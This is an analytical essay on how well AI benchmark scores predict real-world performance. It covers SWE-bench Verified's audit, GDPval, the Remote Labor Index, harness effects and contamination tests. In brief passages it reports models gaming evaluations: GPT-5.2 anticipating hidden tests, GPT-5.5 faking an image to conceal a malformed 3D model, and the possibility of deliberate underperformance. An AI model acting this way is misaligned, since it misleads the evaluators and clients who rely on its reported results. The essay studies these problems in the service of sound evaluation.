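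METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The reviewers were judging patches for old bugs, without the automatic checks they normally use. METR assumed that any patch that failed the tests would also have failed review. When maintainers examined 31 such patches, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for one of 27 bug reports. OpenAI's larger audit, however, found many faulty tests.

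In the study, each model's pass rate on the 95 bug reports closely matched its rate on all 500, even though the 95 came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. So for these models, test results from some projects predicted test results from others well. The prediction failed when the standard changed from passing tests to satisfying a maintainer.

Benchmark scores also matched the direction of progress, since newer models tended to do better both on the tests and with maintainers. METR estimates that the maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. But when METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is unclear from this data whether the gap is widening.

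### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some developers have tried to reduce the mismatch by building benchmarks from work that people are paid to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares several of these. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, written by people with experience in them. A typical task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment company, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. One example is modelling and animating a pair of earbuds. The projects took 29 hours on average. In both benchmarks, human judges compare the AI system's work with a professional's.

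GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks test the kind of digital work that people pay for, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index favours images, video, audio and 3D models, because judges had to be able to assess the results by eye or ear. The two evaluations also gave the model different tools. An employer should therefore not rule the model out for writing reports because of the 2.5%, or rely on the 71% when choosing a model to make animations.

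As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest GDPval score, at 74%, including 14 points from ties. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results for the Remote Labor Index: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best score when the benchmark launched, less than a year earlier, was 2.5%.

Better models explain only part of that rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first evaluations allowed an hour per project and provided little relevant software. The newer ones allow up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. These conditions test the models' abilities more fairly, but a client who runs the same model for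 an hour with fewer tools shouldn't expect 15.8%.

The results also show how hard it is to guess which task types matter. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, so it makes sense for a firm to reweight scores by task length. But on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose, so reweighting by length would not correct those results. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes other jobs that take people hours.

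Even these benchmarks leave out much of the work they are named after. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, excluding any that involve physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham add that in both benchmarks, the worker can find everything they need in the brief and attached files or, for many GDPval tasks, on the open web. Office workers often have to find out what their client wants and which of a hundred files is current. Brand and Burnham expect systems to become more useful as scores rise, but mainly for taking on separate tasks, not for replacing whole jobs. This forecast is reasonable, though they don't test it against workplace data.

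The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It set the agent's threshold using earlier models, for which the agent and the humans then gave nearly the same average. On newer models the agent passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for the human judges. It still ranked the models almost as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90). As in the ImageNet replication, the ranking carried over to new conditions much better than the scores themselves. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the agent passed too many. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model was malformed.

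### From completed tasks to time saved

Many firms care less about how many tasks an agent completes alone than about how much time it saves their staff. METR measured this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. The best models of the time could resolve roughly 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's items alone. But developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

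METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and these were presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have made people less willing to accept the restriction. METR believes AI tools were saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers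 its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

The second trial shows that the mix of tasks depends partly on what the system is good at, which complicates reweighting. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of task because they had agents. If the firm's staff learn to give the agent only short tickets, it will resolve 90% of those it receives, though it would resolve 65% if it received all tickets. Task shares based on last year's tickets may therefore be out of date once staff start using the agent.

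### The same model in a different system

Differences in the system can change results as much as differences in the tasks. The testers may have used a different scaffold, provider or settings from the customer's. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The company that runs the model can matter even more. Several providers may sell access to the same open model, and Epoch AI tested a number of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected requests because they received too many.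 Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any error as a wrong answer. The lower scores therefore reflect bad service more than a less knowledgeable model, but a firm that buys the service will get the same failures.

Other settings matter less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling temperature for another open model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. Developers' published scores on this benchmark also match independent testers' results. A reader can therefore worry less about the exact setup of a short question-and-answer test than of an agent test.

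*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested identical weights through two providers on 128 office tasks and looked for the causes of the difference in scores. The weights scored 26.12 through the first provider and 62.25 through the second. The first rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13. The second cut off answers at 32,768 tokens despite advertising a limit eight times higher. The paper defines the system under test as the combination of the model, the provider's route to it, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the request limits, the tools, the required output format and the testing software.

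They conclude that a score for one route does not transfer to another, which is too strict a rule for buyers. The failures they found came from limits that a firm can check in an afternoon by sending a few large requests, and a firm whose tickets contain no images can ignore the first one. The figures also come from a single run on each route, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the authors' company, Iterate.ai, keeps the tasks private.

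The scaffold made a very large difference to a September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses, ARC Prize's term for the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

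| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on the reasoning setting with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, an adapter run beats the best standard run by 34 points. The adapter runs were also cheaper. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

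Both headline scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the adapter to test what a model can do with its own company's tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including The Next Web's own, set Astra's 99.9% from the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. For someone building a product, the closer estimate comes from the harness that handles the model's memory as the product will. Neither score measures how well Astra fixes bugs, and ARC Prize itself cautions that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, lack the complexity of the real world.

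A model can also act differently when it recognises a test, even if the software is identical. In OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 added the `edit_only` parameter in a Django task because it expected hidden tests to check for it. It would not have had that reason on an ordinary ticket, which has no hidden tests. Anticipating the tests helped its score, but a model that deliberately underperforms on tests would score lower than it performs in use. One case can't show how often this happens or how much it changes scores. An evaluator could measure this by giving a model the same tasks both in the usual test format and disguised as ordinary work, then comparing the results.

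### When mismatch and contamination occur together

Suppose the agent scores 85% on the benchmark but resolves only 60% of the firm's tickets. Contamination or a difference in the tasks could produce this gap. The firm can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

With figures for each type of task, the firm could divide up the gap. Let v_k be type k's share of the test and w_k its share of the firm's work, as before. Let c_k be the success rate the agent would have on that type without exposure, and i_k the number of points that exposure adds in the test. If the system and the task types are the same in both places, then

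$$S - U = \sum_k v_k i_k + \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,c_k$$

where S is the score and U the success rate in use. The first sum is the effect of contamination and the second is the effect of the different mix.

If exposure raised the agent's score on short tasks from 80% to 90% and left its score on long tasks at 40%, contamination accounts for 0.9 × 10, or 9 points of the gap. The difference in task mix accounts for (0.9 − 0.5) × 80 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 40, or 16 points. A fresh test with new items in the old proportions would remove the contamination but still give 76%, which is 16 points above the 60% expected in deployment.

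The order of the corrections matters too, and the safe procedure is to correct each task type's rate for contamination before reweighting. Reweighting the contaminated rates gives 65%, and a firm that then subtracts the nine points of inflation gets 56%, which is too low. Exposure raised only the rate on short tasks, which make up nine tenths of the benchmark but half of the firm's work, so the firm should subtract five points. If exposure had instead raised the rate on long tasks from 20% to 40%, it would have added only two points to the benchmark score but ten to the reweighted forecast. An auditor could then correctly report that contamination barely changed the score, even though the firm's forecast was ten points too high.

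A change of system can also look like contamination. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by 15 points on the same items. If a tester suspects that a model memorised an old benchmark, tries it on newly written items with a simpler scaffold, and sees the score fall by 15 points, the scaffold alone could explain the drop. The drop is evidence of contamination only if the tester keeps the system fixed or runs both sets of items with both scaffolds.

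In METR's study of maintainers, the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches. Anything the models remembered from training affected both results, so contamination can't explain why maintainers accepted fewer patches than the tests did. But the bug reports and their fixes had been public for years, which may have raised both figures. Even the maintainers' acceptance rate of about 21% could therefore be too high for newly reported bugs.

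Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that has now passed, such as one that requires an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened. One could call this contamination, because the model can find an answer that no forecaster would have had, or a mismatch with deployment, because describing the past is a different task from predicting the future. Replacing the task with one about the coming half-year would fix both problems, but only until that half-year ends.

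## What fresh, private and rewritten tests can establish

Evaluators can also respond to contamination by using items written after the model's training cutoff, keeping items private, rewriting old items, or building a new benchmark to match an old one. All four methods aim to restore the no-exposure premise, but they do little to support the deployment-match and same-system premises. For example, replacing an old Python bug with a new one doesn't make a test more informative for a firm that writes Go.

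### Items written after the training cutoff

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can limit scoring to problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff. LiveBench, a broader test, draws on recent sources and, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes, scores answers objectively. Testers of mathematical ability often wait for the next AIME to get new problems.

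If the cutoff is right for every stage of training, none of these items can have been in the training data, but equivalent items could have been. A contest problem from last month may need the same trick as one from 2015, and you can't tell this from its date. Contest problems probably have more older equivalents than a firm's new tasks do, because contests often reuse well-known techniques. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that nobody has yet tried a true held-out test of language models, which would involve searching open training data to verify that it is separate from the test.

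Restricting a test to new items makes the score less precise. Suppose a benchmark gains 300 problems a year and a model's training cutoff was two months ago. Only about 50 problems are new to the model, and a score of 80% on those has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 2.3 on all 300. Difficulty also varies between contests, so two models' scores on problems from different months aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison uses only problems newer than both models' cutoffs, which may leave very few.

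The protection is also temporary. Contest organisers publish their problems and participants post solutions, so a problem that is new to this year's model may be in the training data of next year's. A model with a search tool may find a posted solution during the test.

### Items kept private

A benchmark's owner can keep the items secret, run the models and publish only the scores. The owner can then test every model on the same items for years. But outsiders can't check the scoring and sampling premises. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by examining them, which no outsider could do with a private benchmark.

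Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's items lowers its validity, while publishing its procedures raises it. They recommend a protected pool of items that the owner keeps renewing, with open procedures and independent governance. Readers would know how the owner chose and scored the items, but would still have to trust the owner about any particular item. The argument rests on an economic model rather than a comparison of public and private benchmarks.

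Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, sent closed models the questions in GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K. They believed that companies typically don't train on such questions, which may be true but is hard for an outsider to verify. They also held back a small number of finished problems. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had kept, they would have reason to suspect a leak. This comparison works best if the held-back problems are chosen at random, so that both groups are equally hard.

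Repeated submission weakens a private test even if nobody sees the items, because a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck. The test's owner can reduce this effect by limiting submissions or by testing the chosen version on fresh items.

### Rewritten and generated items

Writing new questions is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that GPQA's 448 questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. Rewriting old questions is much cheaper because a language model can do it. A rewritten question is meant to test the same skill as the original but prevent the tested model from recalling the answer.

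A template goes further by generating new questions with new answers. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. With p pages, f friends and t letters a week to each, the answer is 52pft, and a program can supply new values for every test. A model that has memorised "624" will fail, but one that has learned the formula will solve every version, even if it can't solve a problem with a different structure. Zhang and colleagues point out that templates cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If the owner publishes the program, developers can use it to produce unlimited practice material.

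Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting a benchmark. From 14 language models, they kept the 10 that passed three contamination detectors on all five benchmarks. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on each benchmark. For mild contamination, they trained for one pass on the test items mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples. For intensive contamination, they trained for three passes on the test items alone.

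They judged each rewriting method by two measures. Let r(M, D) be the list of right and wrong results that a clean model M gets on the original benchmark D. Let D′ be the rewritten benchmark and M* the contaminated copy of the model. With n items,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i(M,D)=r_i(M,D')\right]$$

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i(M,D')=r_i(M^*,D')\right]$$

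where the bracket counts 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. Fidelity is high if rewriting leaves a clean model's results unchanged, and resistance is high if contamination does. Sun and colleagues compare results item by item because totals can mislead. If a model solves only questions 1 and 2 of five in the original and only questions 4 and 5 in the rewritten version, it scores 40% both times, but the fidelity is just 0.2.

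These are some of the results for MMLU, averaged over the 10 models:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Answer choices reordered | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
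| New question analysing the same concept | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small edits offered almost no protection against contamination. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions about the same concepts protected much better, but the questions no longer tested the same thing. For example, a question asking for the products of an acid-base reaction was replaced by one asking how the reaction compares with others of its type. Methods meant to preserve meaning could also make the stored answer incorrect, as happened when "At what age can you vote?" became a question about the United States.

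The semantic-duplicate experiments help explain why small edits to test items fail to remove the effects of contamination. A faithfully reworded item is a semantic duplicate of the original, and on some benchmarks, training a model on one version improved its performance on the other about as much as on the version it was trained on.

Both measures also count changes in results that reflect neither a change in meaning nor inflation. Reordering the answer choices leaves nearly every question's meaning intact, yet it changed about 19% of the clean models' results on MMLU. Small models often guess or favour an answer's position, so low fidelity is a reason to inspect the new questions but not proof that they test something else. A resistance of 0.88 means that contamination changed 12% of the results, which would raise the score by 12 points if all of them went from wrong to right but leave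 it unchanged if half went each way. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small edits don't undo the effects of contamination than it is of how inflated a rewritten test's scores will be.

Rewording test items can still reveal that a model depends on their exact wording, as in Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and paraphrased items.

### Re-creating a benchmark

Researchers can also write a new set that matches the old benchmark as a whole, instead of rewriting items one by one. A model that scores lower on the new set may have benefited from exposure to the old one, or the new items may be harder or test something slightly different. To separate these explanations, a tester needs comparison models that have seen neither set, as with any reference set. The ImageNet replication shows that even a careful team can easily make its new items harder by accident.

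Zhang and colleagues took several steps to match GSM1k to GSM8K. They estimated each GSM8K problem's difficulty from the number of arithmetic steps in its solution. They showed annotators three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and asked for new ones with the same number of steps. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. A reviewer checked each problem, and another annotator solved it without seeing the answer. The team discarded problems on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419, and a quality audit reduced these to 1,375. Because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and large numbers are harder for language models, the team kept the 1,205 that best matched GSM8K's distribution of answers.

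"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked in three ways whether its new problem set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. Because these models can't have seen GSM8K in training, their similar scores suggest similar difficulty, but they solve so few of the problems that this is weak evidence about whether the sets are equally hard for a strong model.

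The largest drop on GSM1k was about 8 points, several times the sampling error for sets of this size. (Other papers cite a drop of up to 13 points, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.) Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, so the new problems were probably not much harder in general.

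Even the models whose scores dropped on GSM1k could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability at grade-school arithmetic, but most of that score did not come from memorisation.

The lack of a drop in the leading models doesn't show that their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most five points from exposure. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and they doubt that Mistral took special care to keep test data away from that model alone.

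Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that copied items had caused the drops. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, but their scores barely fell, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Other possible causes are training on similar problems and choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

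In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) formally tested the match between new questions and those in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite commonly believed falsehoods. They could re-create only part of the benchmark. Its adversarial questions were those left after removing any that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. They therefore wrote new questions only for the non-adversarial part of one category, misconceptions, without using language models.

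The new question set had to pass four tests before it was accepted. Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on the new set as on TruthfulQA itself. A language model fine-tuned to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance, and it was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People shown two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The questions in the new set also had to be about as similar in meaning to each other as those in the old set.

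Twenty newer models then took both versions of the test. Some scored lower on the new questions, by as much as 16 points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the difference in scores was uncertain by 7 to 8 points either way, so the test could have missed a difference large enough to explain some of the smaller gaps. A 16-point gap is harder to explain this way. Haimes and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that developers will game evaluations without oversight, because the gaps would look the same if test questions had entered the training data by accident.

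Their results also differ from those for GSM1k, where the leading closed models' scores hardly fell. Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to GSM1k and found evidence that it is distinguishable from GSM8K, so one or both comparisons may be slightly inaccurate. The difference may also come from the tasks, since a strong model can work out an arithmetic answer it has never seen, but knowing whether a particular popular belief is false depends more on having read about it.

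The top score among recent models is about 16 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit gives good reason to think that exposure inflated scores on the older test. But SWE-bench Pro is meant to be harder, and the two sets weren't matched, so the 16-point difference doesn't measure that inflation. To estimate it, a tester would need models of similar ability that had seen neither set, or new bug reports matched to the old ones.

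The cleanest control requires planning before the benchmark is published. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors withhold part of their data and retire the benchmark once models do significantly better on the published part. Choosing the withheld items at random ensures that the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. This would work until the withheld items leaked or training on the published part raised scores on both. Re-created sets have the same weakness. The re-created TruthfulQA set is valid only for models with a training cutoff before January 2024, when parts of it appeared online. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and once released, it can't provide a clean comparison for newer models.

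### Why private benchmarks can saturate too

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They conclude that hiding test data doesn't prevent saturation on its own. If public scores rose mainly because test items leaked, private benchmarks should have kept separating the best models for longer.

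Their index measures how tightly the five best models' scores are bunched. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of items. The index is

$$I = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the saturation index is 0.92, where 1 would mean identical scores. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or above as high saturation.

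The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32, and it can change whether a benchmark is judged saturated. LiveCodeBench, where 3.9 points separate the first and fifth models, has a saturation index of 0.77, which would be practically zero with the usual formula. The two formulas rank the 60 benchmarks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category.

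The comparison of private and public benchmarks is weaker still, because only four of the 60 are private. Overall, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and at that rate there is about a 7% chance that none of four would be. So even finding no highly saturated private benchmarks would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. The index also describes scores at a single date, so it can't show whether private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

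Secrecy is meant to prevent inflated scores, not similar ones, so even a reliable finding that private benchmarks saturate would not show that secrecy fails. If five models can all do nearly everything on a private test, they should all score close to 100%. Scores can also cluster well below that, as on LiveBench, where the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and competing developers could produce it by using similar methods, even if none of their models had seen the test questions.

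High, closely bunched scores on a private test could reflect real capability, practice on similar tasks or leaked items. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation against a fixed kind of test as the explanation, but say they haven't identified the cause. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant and would fit all three explanations.

The leading models solved GSM1k's new problems about as well as GSM8K's old ones, so leaked items can't account for much of their success at grade-school arithmetic. Practice on similar tasks probably accounts for more. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same practice, the newer models lost most of their lead on GSM8K. But models with more pretraining computation kept an advantage, so part of the progress was probably real capability. Keeping a test private doesn't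 prevent practice, because developers can train on similar tasks once they know what kind of questions it contains.

An evaluator can test these explanations for a particular private benchmark. If items have leaked, models should do better on them than on a random set of items held in reserve and never used. If models do equally well on both, the evaluator can try a related task in an unfamiliar format. A model that scored well mainly because it was trained on the old format should lose much of its advantage over models that weren't, while one with the broader ability should keep it.

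## How contaminated benchmarks are audited, reported and withdrawn

Evaluators who use a public benchmark have to decide when to stop reporting its scores. The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python bug reports that OpenAI helped create in 2024 and abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

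Researchers at Princeton University released the original SWE-bench in 2023, taking its bug reports and tests from 12 open-source projects. The agent does not see the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to do so.

Programmers wrote those tests to check one fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report describes how the library ignores one of its settings. To pass, an agent has to make the library print a warning about that setting, in the exact words the project's programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't read.

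To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699. Three developers rated each item for how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a good fix. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 items. It then chose 500 of these, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and picking the rest at random. Even so, the reviewers expected only 45 of the 500 to take a programmer more than an hour.

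OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed unfair items and not just hard ones. OpenAI published all the reviewers' ratings. It also warned that training data drawn from the internet probably included the tasks, because the projects were public.

### The audit of February 2026

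By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. It took the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

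The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they required a detail of the solution that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for an item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. An item from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

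OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the item's ID, description, tests and reference fix, and 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, another model graded how much the reply revealed about the item. When a reply looked like strong evidence of contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed these examples by hand. For some items, all three models could reproduce the fix or details of the description.

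OpenAI concluded that a higher score on the benchmark no longer meant a model was meaningfully better at software development, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same.

### Whether the evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gave that share as 59.4%, which is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI chose those 138 because a model kept failing them, so we would expect unfair tests to be much more common there than among the other 362.

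The other 362 items may also be flawed. An audit of failures can find tests that reject good fixes but is badly suited to finding tests that accept bad ones, because the bad fixes pass. Maintainers reviewing patches for METR rejected some that had passed the tests without fixing the bug. The 16% is therefore a minimum, and it mostly counts errors that lower scores.

OpenAI described the faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. It failed only about 30 items, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. The score alone can't show whether the model worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, remembered them from training,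 or whether the items were less unfair than the reviewers thought.

The best evidence that exposure raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. If GPT-5.2 passed all 31 because of exposure, exposure could account for a gain of that size. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of these items earlier models had solved, and it shows GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one, the Django item with the `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 might have passed some of the others by guessing well. OpenAI could check this by giving it bug reports newer than its training cutoff, with equally unfair tests, and counting how many it solved.

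The recall examples show that exposure happened, but some are weaker evidence than others. GPT-5 had the reference fix, so its prompts could steer a model towards the answer over 15 turns. GPT-5.2's prompt included the end of a bug report asking Django not to query the database when a username is missing. Any Django programmer could infer most of the fix from that. The only distinctive part of the reply was its check for a missing password, which the real fix also includes. Gemini's reply is much stronger evidence, because its prompt contained nothing about the bug except the item's ID. OpenAI could have measured the method's false-positive rate by running it on bugs fixed after the models' training cutoffs.

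The published audit also doesn't give the number of items that each model could recall, or compare success rates on recalled and unrecalled items of similar difficulty. Without those figures, nobody can estimate how much exposure affected the scores. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that the benchmark had become a poor way to tell the leading models apart, but not that the gains came mainly from exposure. The leading models' scores differed by a few points at most, while at least 16% of the items had unfair tests and an unknown number had been exposed.

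### The benchmark's authors, Epoch AI and the critics

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, agreed that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for testing the leading models, but for a different reason. In the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, he said the benchmark was saturated at 93.9% and that any developer below that score still had room to improve. The second point is reasonable because a low score on an exposed test is still evidence that a model lacks the capability.

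Press (2026) later rejected the claim that public source material makes SWE-bench invalid. He argued that models had not memorised the answers, because they scored close to 0% at first. The fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so the low scores do show that having the fixes somewhere in the pretraining data wasn't enough to pass. But this applies only to the models of 2023. Later models are larger and were trained after the benchmark had gathered the bug reports and fixes in one file.

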